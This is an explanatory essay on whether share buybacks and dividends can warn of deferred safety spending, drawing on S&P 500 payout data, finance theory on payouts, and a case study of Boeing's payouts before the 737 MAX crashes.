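# Share buybacks and dividends as a warning sign of deferred safety spending

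## How companies return cash to shareholders and how safety work gets put off

A company that brings in more cash than it needs can give some of it to its shareholders, mainly through dividends and buybacks. A dividend is cash the company pays shareholders for each share they hold. In a buyback, also called a share repurchase, the company buys its own shares. Dividends and buybacks together make up a company's payouts.

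Shareholder payouts come up in arguments about safety because of a few disasters. The American aircraft maker Boeing, the Californian gas and electricity utility PG&E and the oil company BP all paid large sums to shareholders in years when, according to critics and some official inquiries, they cut or delayed safety work. Payouts are public but safety budgets mostly are not, so if heavy payouts tend to accompany neglected safety work, investors, insurers and regulators could treat them as a warning sign. A similar question arises for AI companies that pay no dividends and spend their spare money mainly on computing power. Whether heavy payouts could work as a warning sign depends partly on accounting.

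### Dividends as promises, buybacks as options

A company's board sets a dividend as an amount per share, usually every quarter in the United States, and every shareholder receives it. In a buyback, only shareholders who sell get cash. The company usually buys shares on the stock exchange, but it can also use a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees or investors sell shares to the company or to outside buyers.

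Shareholders who don't sell gain in another way, because the same profit is divided among fewer shares. A company with $1 billion of profit and 100 million shares earns $10 per share. If it buys back 5 million of them, it earns $10.53 per share on the same profit. The bank ING estimated that buybacks reduced the share count of Alphabet, Google's parent, by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, and that this alone added about 2% a year to earnings per share. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the estimate in *微软等五家科技巨头的AI支出激增挤压回购* (2026).

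Boards treat dividends and buybacks very differently. Many shareholders rely on dividends for income, and investors tend to see a cut as a sign that management expects worse times. Iyer, Rao and Xu (2022), in *Politics and Regulation of Share Repurchases*, describe dividends as the stronger commitment and say companies are "very reluctant" to cut them, so they end up paying them whatever the state of the economy. Boards are therefore slow to raise dividends. In a review of the previous year's dividends by S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), its analyst Howard Silverblatt said companies still wanted more assurance from Washington before taking on higher "long-term dividend commitments".

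The board typically authorises buybacks up to a maximum amount and leaves the timing to management. The company is not obliged to spend the money, so announced buybacks are a poor guide to how much stock it will buy, and payout totals should include only completed purchases.

The difference shows up clearly in the totals for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. These are the figures that S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) published, rounded to the nearest billion dollars:

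| Period | Dividends ($bn) | Buybacks ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 456 | 806 |
| 2019 | 485 | 729 |
| 2020 | 483 | 520 |
| 2021 | 511 | 882 |
| 2022 | 565 | 923 |
| 2023 | 588 | 795 |
| 2024 | 630 | 943 |
| 12 months to September 2025 | 665 | 1,020 |

In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, companies cut buybacks by 29% and dividends by less than 1%. Buybacks also fell in 2019 and 2023, while dividends rose in both years.

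Something similar happened in 2026 at five technology companies, this time because they wanted the cash for AI. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together cut their buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, according to 金融界. Their dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37.0 billion.

Dividends and buybacks affect other spending, including safety spending, in different ways. A company that is short of cash can stop buying back shares. If it has promised a dividend and won't cut it, it may have to borrow more or cut investment or maintenance. A large buyback suggests that the company had money to spare and chose to spend it on its own shares.

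### The scale of US payouts, and the law on buybacks

S&P 500 companies spent a record $1.02 trillion on buybacks in the twelve months to September 2025. Dividends brought their total payouts to $1.685 trillion. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that twenty companies accounted for about half of the buybacks in the third quarter of 2025, and Apple alone has spent $755 billion on buybacks over ten years. But 436 companies in the index bought back at least some shares in the twelve months to September.

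Buybacks picked up again in 2026, even though the big technology companies cut back. The research firm Birinyi Associates, which keeps its own count, put completed S&P 500 buybacks at $825.4 billion for the first nine months of the year, 15% more than a year earlier. Banks and energy companies were among those buying more, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). S&P Global expects dividends to total more than $700 billion for 2026.

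Buybacks on this scale are fairly recent. A company that buys its own shares in the market can push up their price, and so risks being accused of manipulation. In 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, removed much of that risk with Rule 10b-18, a legal protection known as a safe harbour. According to the SEC, a company that meets the rule's four conditions is not liable for manipulation based on the manner, timing, price or volume of its purchases. Broadly, it must use only one broker a day, stay out of the market at the opening and just before the close, bid no higher than independent buyers have, and limit its purchases to a quarter of the share's average daily trading. When the SEC revised the rule in 2003, it explained that the conditions are meant to minimise the effect on the market price. They are voluntary, so a company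 that does not meet them loses the protection but has not automatically broken the law.

Iyer and colleagues credit the rule with setting off a dramatic increase in buybacks. According to McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*, buybacks had overtaken dividends by 1997. The rule's volume condition limits how fast a company can buy its shares but doesn't cap how much it buys over a year. Because the rule deals only with manipulation, a company with years of overdue repairs gets the same protection as one with none.

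Congress introduced a tax on buybacks forty years later, in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. Since the start of 2023, companies have owed 1% of their net buybacks, meaning the value of the shares they buy minus the value of the shares they issue. Iyer and colleagues write that supporters hoped the tax would steer cash towards workers and socially responsible investment, but it seems too small to have much effect. S&P Dow Jones Indices put its cost at 0.40% of the S&P 500's operating earnings over the twelve months to September 2025, and Silverblatt called it "a manageable expense" that had not affected overall buybacks. He thought a 2% rate would have an effect, though some of the money would then move into dividends.

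### Following the cash

Every dollar that comes into a company either goes out again or stays in the bank. That gives an identity which holds for any company in any year:

**operating cash flow + new borrowing + new shares = investment + payouts + change in cash held**

Operating cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying staff, suppliers and taxes, but before investing in plant and equipment. New borrowing is what the company borrows minus what it repays, and "new shares" means the money it raises by issuing shares.

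A company that brings in $10 billion from its operations and borrows $1 billion can spend $2 billion on plant, $3 billion on dividends and $6 billion on buybacks without changing its cash balance. Its payout share, which is dividends plus buybacks divided by operating cash flow over the same period, is $9 billion divided by $10 billion, or 90%. The payout share of the five technology companies fell from 27.4% in the first nine months of 2025 to 9.3% in the same months of 2026, according to 金融界. A payout share can exceed 100% if the company borrows or draws down its savings to pay shareholders.

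A related measure, net payouts, subtracts the money a company raises by issuing new shares. Without this correction, a company that raises cash from shareholders while paying it out to them can appear to return more than it does. The correction can be large. Although 2026 was a year of record buybacks, US companies as a group issued more equity than they retired in the second quarter, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026).

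The identity has to balance, but it doesn't show which item determined which. In the example, it would be just as correct to say that the $1 billion loan paid for half the new plant as to say that it paid for a sixth of the buyback. The totals would be the same whether the board funded every project worth doing and gave shareholders the remainder, or set the payout first and fit all other spending to what was left.

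Now suppose this company also postponed $100 million of safety inspections due that year. The first column below shows its published accounts. The other two show what the accounts would have looked like if it had borrowed the money to do the inspections, ignoring tax.

| $bn | Inspections postponed | Inspections done, as a running cost | Inspections done, as investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
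| New borrowing | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Investment in plant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Dividends | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Buybacks | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Change in cash held | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payout share | 90% | 90.9% | 90% |

An outsider sees only the first column. None of its figures is unusual, and they differ from those in the other two columns by less than fuel prices or a late customer payment can shift them in a normal year. The payout share doesn't help either, because postponing the inspections left it unchanged in one case and slightly lowered it in the other, where skipping a running cost raised operating cash flow. If the company had done the inspections as a running cost and trimmed its buyback to pay for them, its payout share would have been 89.9%, which an outsider could not distinguish from 90%.

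### Running costs, investment and the temptation to wait

The two right-hand columns differ because accountants sort safety work into two kinds. Inspections, training, routine repairs and the salaries of safety engineers are generally running costs, which the company deducts from profit in full in the year it spends the money. A new pipeline or a replacement control system is an investment. The company pays for it up front but spreads the charge against profit over the life of the asset. If it spends $100 million on a pipe that should last forty years, profit falls by $2.5 million a year. The distinction is not always clear. International accounting rules, for example, let a company treat a major periodic inspection as part of the cost of the asset.

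Managers can have reasons to put off either kind of spending. Postponing a running cost raises this year's profit by the full amount, and so raises earnings per share, which investors watch closely. Postponing an investment does little for this year's profit but frees just as much cash. A technology specialist at JPMorgan said in a client note, quoted by 金融界, that investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow, the cash left after investment.

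Deferred safety spending here means spending on safety work that a company has identified, or is required to do, but postpones. It excludes hazards that nobody had noticed and real savings, where a company finds a cheaper way to do the same job equally well. Postponed work joins the company's backlog, which is the identified maintenance or safety work it has not yet done. A backlog can grow while spending stays level. If a network needs $100 million of upkeep a year and the company spends $80 million, the accounts show steady spending, but after five years the company is a full year's work behind.

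Postponing safety work is sure to save money immediately, while the harm is uncertain and may come years later, when other managers are in charge, and fall partly on people outside the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose that skipping $100 million of inspections raises the chance of a $10 billion accident that year from 1% to 3%. The added risk costs $200 million on average, twice what the company saves, so skipping the inspections is a bad decision even in purely financial terms. Yet 97 times out of 100 the year ends without an accident and the decision looks like good cost control. A company that skipped them every year for ten years would still have about a 74% chance of a clean record, against 90% for a company that did the work every year, so neither the board nor an outside investor could learn much from a decade without accidents.

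### What outsiders can see

Readers can work out a listed company's payout share from its annual accounts alone. The cash flow statement lists operating cash flow, total investment in plant and equipment, borrowing and repayment, dividends, buybacks and money from new shares. Buybacks have become easier to follow because the SEC changed its disclosure requirements for them in 2003.

Safety spending has no line of its own in a company's accounts. Running costs are included in operating expenses, and investments in a total that may also cover new factories and office software. The maintenance backlog doesn't appear among the company's debts either, because under both US and international rules a company generally does not record future maintenance as a liability before the work is done. Companies normally don't publish their safety budgets, the sums engineers requested but didn't get, the lists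 of overdue jobs, or the memos approving another year's delay.

Regulated utilities are a partial exception. Their regulators set authorised spending, the amount a utility may collect from customers for a stated kind of work. Outsiders can compare this amount with what the utility actually spent, if they can find that out. For most other companies, the internal papers tend to become public only after an accident, when investigators and courts can demand them.

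## Three views of what payouts say about safety

Accounts don't show whether a company decided its payouts or its investment first, so people who agree on the figures can still disagree about what they mean for safety. Some critics of buybacks think payouts divert money from safety work. Many finance scholars think payouts are the money left over after a company has funded everything worth doing. A third, more modest view is that heavy payouts prove the company could have afforded the safety work it put off, whether or not they caused the delay.

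### Payouts as money taken from safety

In *Stock buybacks* (2015), the economist William Lazonick makes the fullest case that payouts do damage. He contrasts two ways of running a large company. Under "retain-and-reinvest", which he associates with big American companies in the post-war decades, a company keeps its profits and invests them in its workers' skills. Under "downsize-and-distribute", which spread from the 1980s, it lays off experienced and often more expensive workers and passes the cash to shareholders. He later added "dominate-and-distribute", a transitional stage in which a company still dominates its market thanks to earlier investment but already puts shareholders first. If he is right, the effects on safety could take years to appear, because the pipes, plants and skills a company built up earlier keep working for a while.

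Lazonick attributes the change to executive pay. Among the 500 highest-paid American executives, gains from shares and share options made up between 66% and 84% of pay each year from 2006 to 2013. Stock awards often depend on the company reaching a quarterly target for earnings per share, and options are worth more the higher the share price is when the executive uses them. Buybacks help companies reach those targets and help raise the share price. He calls this personal benefit "the only logical explanation" for buybacks on the open market.

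The argument about pay also applies to safety. Suppose a company earns $1 billion, or $10 a share, and its executives get a bonus if earnings reach $10.50 a share. They can reach the target by buying back just under 5% of the shares or, ignoring tax, by postponing $50 million of maintenance. They can also do some of each, using the money saved on maintenance to help pay for the buyback.

Lazonick also attacks the doctrine that companies should maximise value for shareholders. Its defenders argue that only shareholders invest without a guaranteed return, so they should get whatever is left after everyone else is paid. He replies that workers and taxpayers invest in companies without guarantees too. People who live beside a gas pipeline seem an even clearer case, since they bear the risk of postponed repairs and get none of the cash. He adds that companies have historically paid for investment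 mostly out of retained profits and rarely by selling shares. If so, payouts use up the main source of money for investment.

His own figures complicate this account, because most of the increase in payouts came early. For 248 large companies, payouts rose from 47% of profits in 1981 to 79% over the decade from 1984 to 1993, and then to 84% from 2004 to 2013. Between those two decades, the main change was in the mix, as buybacks rose from 25% of profits to 47% and dividends shrank. The total should matter more than the mix if the worry is that payouts leave too little money for investment, but the mix matters a great deal if the worry is what motivates executives.

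The 2015 paper is about jobs, wages and innovation. Lazonick and the economist Mustafa Erdem Sakinç applied the theory to safety in The American Prospect in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. They argued that the executives' pursuit of profit and a higher share price "resulted in management decisions that contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes". Les Leopold, who runs the Labor Institute, went further in *Did Stock Buybacks Knock the Bolts Out of Boeing?*, published by Common Dreams. He wrote that "finding the money for stock repurchases inevitably leads to cost-cutting", and listed preventive maintenance, health and safety, and quality control among the things companies cut. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a company can also borrow the money or draw on its savings, and some have more cash than they need.

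### Payouts as what is left over

The rival account, the residual theory of payouts, starts with investment. Iyer and colleagues define the best payout as *C − I\**, where *C* is the cash a company has available after its debt payments and *I\** is the amount it needs to fund every project that is worth more than it costs. A company with $10 billion available and $6 billion of worthwhile projects should pay out $4 billion. Under this theory, a large payout is a sign that the company has run out of good uses for its money.

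The theory builds on a 1961 paper by Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani, which Douglas Diamond explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015). They held two things fixed, the cash coming into the company and its real investments, and asked whether the size of the dividend would then matter to shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, $1 billion of spare cash, and a business worth $9 billion once it has made its planned investments. Each share is worth $100. Ignoring taxes, the outcome for someone who keeps a share is the same under any payout policy:

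| Payout policy | Cash received per share | Value of the share afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn dividend | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| $1bn buyback | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $2bn dividend, with $1bn raised from new shares | $20 | $80 | $100 |

In the last row, the new investors own $1 billion of a $9 billion company, which leaves $8 billion for the original shares.

Miller and Modigliani wrote of "the irrelevance of dividend policy, given investment policy". Their theorem assumes that payouts don't change investment policy, so if safety work is part of that policy, the theorem cannot show that payouts leave safety work unchanged. Suppose the company instead raises its dividend by skipping $100 million of inspections, and this adds $200 million to its expected accident costs. Each share pays $11 and is then worth $88, so shareholders are $1 per share worse off. But if investors don't know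 that the inspections were skipped, they will still value the share at $90, and shareholders will appear to be $1 per share better off.

Miller knew that hidden information could change the result, and in a 1985 paper with Kevin Rock he examined what happens when investors treat a bigger dividend as news about the company's prospects. Diamond explains in Chicago Booth Review that this can distort investment decisions. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, object that the 1961 assumptions in effect require a company to pay out all its spare cash, so the theorem doesn't cover companies that hoard it. Diamond thinks Miller and Modigliani would have agreed that hoarding matters, but would have called it an investment decision.

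Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, worried that managers would hoard and waste cash. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project whose expected returns, in today's money, exceed its cost. Managers are tempted to spend this cash on growth that hurts shareholders, because running a bigger company brings them more power and higher pay, and creates promotions for the people below them. The problem, he wrote, is "how to motivate managers to disgorge the cash". Payouts leave managers with less to waste and force them to seek money for new projects from investors, who can then judge whether the projects are any good.

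Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices had risen tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Consumption had fallen, so he thought the industry should shrink. But companies kept exploring for oil, though each dollar they spent returned an estimated 60 to 90 cents in present value. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

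Jensen favoured debt as a way to force cash out of companies because a board can cut a dividend, but lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses its payments. He thought this pressure would help managers overcome resistance to cutbacks, which he noted involve cancelling or delaying many projects. He had exploration and excess refining capacity in mind, but the pressure of debt does not ensure that managers will cancel wasteful projects and keep inspections. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), Jensen's paper "radically transformed" how economists understand payouts.

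In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, Fried and Wang (2018) challenged the figures that critics of buybacks use most. From 2007 to 2016, S&P 500 companies paid shareholders $7 trillion, or 96% of their profits. But they also issued $3.3 trillion of new shares, so their net payouts were 50% of profits. Net payouts were 41% of profits across all listed American companies, which include younger ones that take in more from shareholders than they pay out. Investment rose to a record level, and companies' cash holdings grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion.

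The correction is important, but it rests on a broad count of new shares. Fried and Wang include $1.6 trillion of shares that companies sold for cash and $2.3 trillion of shares that companies gave to employees, who later sold them to investors. A company that pays an engineer in shares saves on wages but doesn't receive cash that it could spend on a new valve. The totals also cover the whole market, and money saved by one company doesn't pay for maintenance at another. Fried and Wang say they do not address whether pressure from shareholders leads some companies to pay out too much.

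Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, defends buybacks at the level of the individual company. In *Do Share Buybacks Really Destroy Long-Term Value?*, Edmans (2020) wrote, "Companies make investment decisions first and buy back stock out of surplus cash." He compares a good chief executive to a homeowner who replaces the roof and refurbishes the kitchen, then decides that further improvements aren't worth the cost and spends the money on the children's education. He points to studies in which companies buy back more shares when they have poor growth opportunities and excess capital. The Irish Times' *Stock buy-backs don’t always deserve their bad reputation* cites a survey in which finance executives also said that buybacks come after investment.

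Edmans also tested the claim about bonuses. The British government commissioned him and the accounting firm PwC to study the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies. They found that no company in the index used a buyback between 2007 and 2017 to hit an earnings-per-share target it would otherwise have missed. This is good evidence about Britain in those years, but American executives may behave differently. Edmans accepts that some buybacks are harmful, citing research in which companies that bought back shares to meet analysts' forecasts cut jobs and investment. He blames short-term pay and the focus on quarterly earnings, and thinks reformers should address those rather than buybacks.

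On this point he is closer to Lazonick than their conclusions suggest. Both think that badly designed pay can lead executives to buy back shares and to cut spending they should have kept. If so, a heavy buyback and a growing maintenance backlog could both result from the same bonus scheme. Banning the buyback might then do little to reduce the backlog, but seeing the buyback would still give an outsider some reason to ask about maintenance.

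### Would stopping a buyback pay for safety?

Defenders of payouts object that a law against buybacks leaves the money with the same managers. Iyer and colleagues argue that a chief executive may spend it on "pet projects" rather than on workers or safety, so rules aimed directly at the desired spending are likely to work better. They also expect limits on payouts to reduce investment in the long run, because investors will put up less money if it is harder to get any back. The oil companies Jensen described support the first argument, since they kept their cash and spent much of it badly. These arguments are a strong objection to buyback bans as a safety policy, but a much weaker defence of a particular company that skipped repairs, because its managers were free to spend the money on them.

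A more basic problem with the residual theory is that a safety project can be worthwhile for society but not for the company. In the earlier example, $100 million of inspections reduce expected accident costs by $200 million. If the company would have to pay only 40% of the cost of an accident, with victims and taxpayers paying the rest, the inspections would save it only $80 million on average. They would therefore fail the theory's test for worthwhile investment, and the $100 million would count as spare cash. The company can follow the theory exactly and still neglect safety. Iyer and colleagues list spending more on employee safety than regulations require as one possible form of overinvestment. The theory therefore relies on regulators and courts to make neglect expensive enough for the company.

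This view also describes buybacks better than dividends, which boards try to protect even in a bad year. And payouts don't always come from spare cash. In *Financing Payouts*, Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz show that companies often raise money from lenders and investors while paying shareholders. A company that borrows to fund a buyback may have good tax reasons, but it isn't handing out a surplus in any ordinary sense.

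Lazonick rejects the idea that managers work through a given list of worthwhile projects. He and Ken Jacobson wrote in The American Prospect that it is "nonsense" to suppose that Apple, Microsoft and the other largest buyers of their own shares have run out of opportunities. They argue that executives who concentrate on payouts lose the ability to see what their companies could do. Something similar could happen with safety, since a company that stopped looking for hazards would know of fewer repairs to postpone.

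When defenders of buybacks pointed out that many of the biggest buyers also spend heavily on research, Jacobson and Lazonick replied that the research was unproductive. They cited 17 American drug companies that spent $526 billion on research in a decade while paying out slightly more than their combined profits. They may be right about those companies, but if high and low spending both count as signs of damage, spending figures can't show whether the damage occurred.

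### Payouts as proof that the company could have paid

If the residual theory is right about a company and its buyback was spare money, then the company had that money when it postponed its safety work. This claim, which might be called proof of means, doesn't depend on why the company made the payout or whether the payout affected any other budget. It rebuts the excuse of a lack of funds, since a company that spent $6 billion on its own shares cannot easily claim that it lacked $100 million for inspections.

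Critics of companies often use this argument, usually mixed with stronger claims. Iyer and colleagues report a clear example from outside safety, in which the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, complained that Verizon had bought back $5 billion of shares while telling striking employees that it couldn't afford better pay and health care. They also describe a 2008 letter in which members of Congress told five oil companies that the $194 billion they had spent on buybacks could have paid for 5 million plug-in hybrid cars. The Verizon example is much stronger, because the company had said it lacked the money. Nobody had asked the oil companies to buy cars, so that comparison mostly shows how large the buybacks were.

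In their article on Boeing, Lazonick and Sakinç noted that an entirely new aircraft would have cost an estimated $7 billion more than the 737 MAX, about as much as Boeing later spent on buybacks in an average year. They saw "executive culpability" in the crashes, but wrote that why Boeing didn't build the new aircraft needed further investigation. It was sensible to stop there, because the comparison shows roughly what Boeing could afford but doesn't explain its choice.

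Whether a payout shows that a company could afford safety work also depends on timing. Boeing decided on the 737 MAX in 2011 and resumed buybacks only in 2013, so those buybacks are weak evidence of what it could afford when it decided. For a payout to count as evidence of deferred safety spending, the company must also have known about the work or been required to do it, and money must have been the obstacle. If a utility is waiting for permits or cannot hire enough qualified welders, a large dividend doesn't show that it could have finished the work sooner.

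When these conditions hold, Fried and Wang's findings strengthen the case for blame. They argue that listed companies had plenty of cash and could usually raise more by selling shares. That makes it less likely that payouts left too little money for safety work, but it also makes it harder for a company to say it had no choice. To establish that the neglect caused an accident, investigators would still need to show that the postponed work would have prevented it.

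A payout shows that a company could afford more safety work, but this is almost no use for predicting which companies neglect safety, because most large companies could afford more. About 87% of S&P 500 companies bought back shares in the year to September 2025. If one company in twenty were seriously neglecting safety, and all of those companies bought back shares, learning that a company had bought back shares would raise the chance that it was seriously neglecting safety from 5% to only 5.7%. An outsider might learn more from unusually large payouts, but that would depend on how often careful companies make them too.

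### What evidence would settle the disagreements

The best evidence that payouts competed with safety work would be internal papers from the time. An email in which a manager cuts the inspection budget to protect the dividend would be close to decisive, and so would a budget that set the payout first and left engineers the remainder. The claim would be weaker if the safety department had left part of its budget unspent, or if the company had postponed the same work in years when it paid shareholders little. Published totals cannot show whether payouts displaced safety work. As Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015) explain, companies that buy back more shares tend to invest less, but the standard interpretation is that poor growth prospects cause both. To separate the two effects, researchers need to find companies that bought back shares for some reason unrelated to their prospects.

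Poor growth prospects are a less convincing excuse for neglecting safety than for building fewer factories, since an old pipeline needs inspecting whether or not the business is growing. But company age also complicates comparisons across firms. Fried and Wang found that S&P 500 companies had been listed for 31 years on average, against 12 for other public companies, and the older group paid out far more. Older companies may well have older equipment, so heavy payers could have more accidents even if payouts played no part. A fair test would compare companies in the same industry with equipment of similar age, include heavy payers that never had an accident, and measure safety directly, using data such as injury rates, violations or overdue repairs. Iyer and colleagues found no sign that companies that buy back shares treat workers or the environment worse, but broad ratings of social responsibility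 could easily miss a maintenance backlog.

High payouts can be a warning sign without causing safety neglect, since the same bonus scheme could produce both, but outsiders must be able to recognize the sign before an accident. Testing this would mean choosing a threshold in advance, such as payouts above 90% of operating cash flow for three years, and applying it to every company in an industry using only the accounts available at the time. Researchers would then count how many companies the rule flagged, how many of those turned out to have neglected safety, and how many neglectful companies it missed. The rule would also have to give outsiders information that inspection reports and past violations didn't.

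## Boeing's buybacks before the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, a short- and medium-haul airliner that dates from the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered software that pushed the plane's nose down.

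### What Boeing took in and paid out

Boeing stopped buying back shares in 2009, during the financial crisis and costly problems with its new 787 airliner. It announced that it would start again in late January 2013. The figures below come from its annual reports and are in billions of dollars, with payout shares calculated before rounding.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Buybacks | Dividends | Research and development | Payout share |
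|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 2014 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 92% |
| 2015 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 99% |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 93% |
| 2017 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 2018 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 84% |
| 2019 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 | n/a |

From 2013 to 2018, Boeing paid its shareholders $57 billion, or 87% of its operating cash flow, which is calculated after subtracting research spending. It spent about as much on research in 2018 as in 2013, although operating cash flow had nearly doubled. A temporary rise in research spending in 2016 came mostly from a $1.2 billion charge for two 787 test aircraft that Boeing had given up trying to sell.

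Lazonick and Sakinç calculated in The American Prospect that Boeing paid shareholders more than it earned from the start of 2013 to March 2019, with dividends equal to 42% of profits and buybacks equal to another 104%. A company can pay out more than its profits without borrowing if it receives cash before that cash counts as profit. Airlines pay deposits on aircraft long before delivery, and Lazonick and Sakinç say Boeing was passing some of those deposits on to shareholders.

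Published totals for the buybacks differ slightly. Lazonick and Sakinç give $43.1 billion through March 2019. TheBlaze's opinion column *Boeing burns billions, now begs for a $15 billion lifeline* gives $43.5 billion, which seems to include all of 2019. The annual reports add up to $43.4 billion. The main official account of the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It takes its payout figures from Lazonick, giving $43.1 billion for buybacks and $17.4 billion for dividends "between 2013 and 2019". Both totals stop in March 2019, and Boeing paid roughly another $3.5 billion in dividends before the end of that year.

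Those later dividends illustrate how reluctant boards are to cut them. Boeing made all of its 2019 first-quarter buybacks before mid-March (Boeing, 2019) and suspended the programme in April, but it kept paying dividends. In the last quarter of 2019, with the MAX still grounded, Boeing's operations used up $2.2 billion of cash, yet the company paid $1.2 billion in dividends (Boeing, 2020), which had to come from borrowing or savings.

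According to Fortune, Boeing's leaders committed in 2016 to returning all of the company's free cash flow to shareholders. On paper this fits the residual theory, in which investment comes first. But once managers have promised shareholders everything left over, each extra dollar they spend on an aircraft reduces the payout investors expect. Boeing at first paid out more than it had promised, returning 124% of the free cash flow reported in Boeing (2018) for 2016 and 109% for 2017.

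### The board's decision between the crashes

On 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's board authorised up to $20 billion of buybacks and raised the quarterly dividend by 20%, to $2.055 a share. In Boeing's (2018) announcement, Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, said the company saw "significant opportunities" in its markets. Bloomberg's *Boeing Sets New $20 Billion Buyback Plan, Raises Dividend 20%* (2018) called the buyback limit a record.

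The $20 billion buyback limit that Boeing's board set in December 2018 looks badly timed in hindsight, but the board had also set new limits in the previous two Decembers. Boeing (2016) announced a $14 billion limit and a 30% dividend increase, and Boeing (2017) announced an $18 billion limit and a 20% increase. Each limit replaced the one before. Boeing had used only $9 billion of the $18 billion, so the new limit let management spend another $11 billion. According to Boeing (2018), management expected to spread the new purchases over 24 months from January 2019, or about $10 billion a year, slightly more than in 2017 or 2018.

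By then Boeing knew that its software had played a part in the crash. It had described the software to airlines on 10 November, and its engineers were working on a fix. In a risk assessment completed on 11 December, six days before the board's decision, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later revealed the assessment, but it was an internal FAA document, and Boeing's directors may not have known about it.

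The decision probably didn't take money away from the fix. Boeing (2019) reported $8.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2018 and forecast up to $17.5 billion of operating cash flow for the coming year. An analyst told Fortune (2019) that there was "no hint that there's anything that could derail this".

Grounding the aircraft and halting deliveries until the fix was ready would have been a much more expensive way to protect passengers. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which comes to $624 million to $780 million a month at the peak rate of 52 aircraft. The December decision is therefore better evidence of the board's expectations than of cuts to safety spending. Directors who thought a long grounding was likely would have had good reason to keep the cash, but Boeing spent $2.3 billion on its own shares in the ten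 weeks before the second crash. By January 2020, it estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion.

### Could the money have paid for a new aircraft?

Critics often claim that Boeing should have spent its buyback money on an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Boeing’s Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others* makes this argument, contrasting $68 billion of payouts since 2010 with the "all-new airplanes" Boeing didn't build.

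Comparisons of Boeing's buybacks with the extra cost of developing a new aircraft, rather than fitting new engines to the 737, usually use Lazonick and Sakinç's figure of $7 billion. That figure matches 2011 estimates by Richard Aboulafia, then an analyst at the aviation consultancy Teal Group, who put a new aircraft at about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 at about $3 billion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites Aboulafia.

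At least one retelling misstates what the figure means. *Boeing illustrates that defending corporations seeking profit distribution over innovation* (Willies, 2024) quotes the broadcaster Thom Hartmann as saying that a new plane costs "around $7 billion" in total. Aboulafia's numbers put the total $3 billion higher.

A 737 replacement might have cost far more than $10 billion. Aboulafia wrote in 2015 that production losses on the 787, Boeing's most recent all-new airliner, had passed $26 billion and would probably reach $30 billion, on top of development costs. The 787 is bigger than the 737 and used a lot of new technology, so a 737 replacement might well have gone better. If the replacement had cost $30 billion in all, it would have cost $27 billion more than fitting new engines to the 737. That difference is about two-thirds of what Boeing spent on buybacks from 2013 to 2018. Under Aboulafia's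 original estimates, the difference would have been about a sixth of that spending. Boeing could have covered either amount over those six years and still had money for shareholders.

But those buybacks came after Boeing's 2011 choice, and the evidence from that year is mostly about time and customers. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that Boeing would probably respond with a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade. He said customers had "a real hard time understanding" why an old design with new engines made sense.

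A few months later American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. In July it ordered 260 Airbus planes and agreed to take 100 of the existing 737s and 100 with new engines. By the end of August Boeing had launched the MAX, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says Boeing's executives worried about both the cost of a new aircraft and the time it would take to develop. But extra cash in 2011 could not have given American Airlines a newly designed aircraft within a few years.

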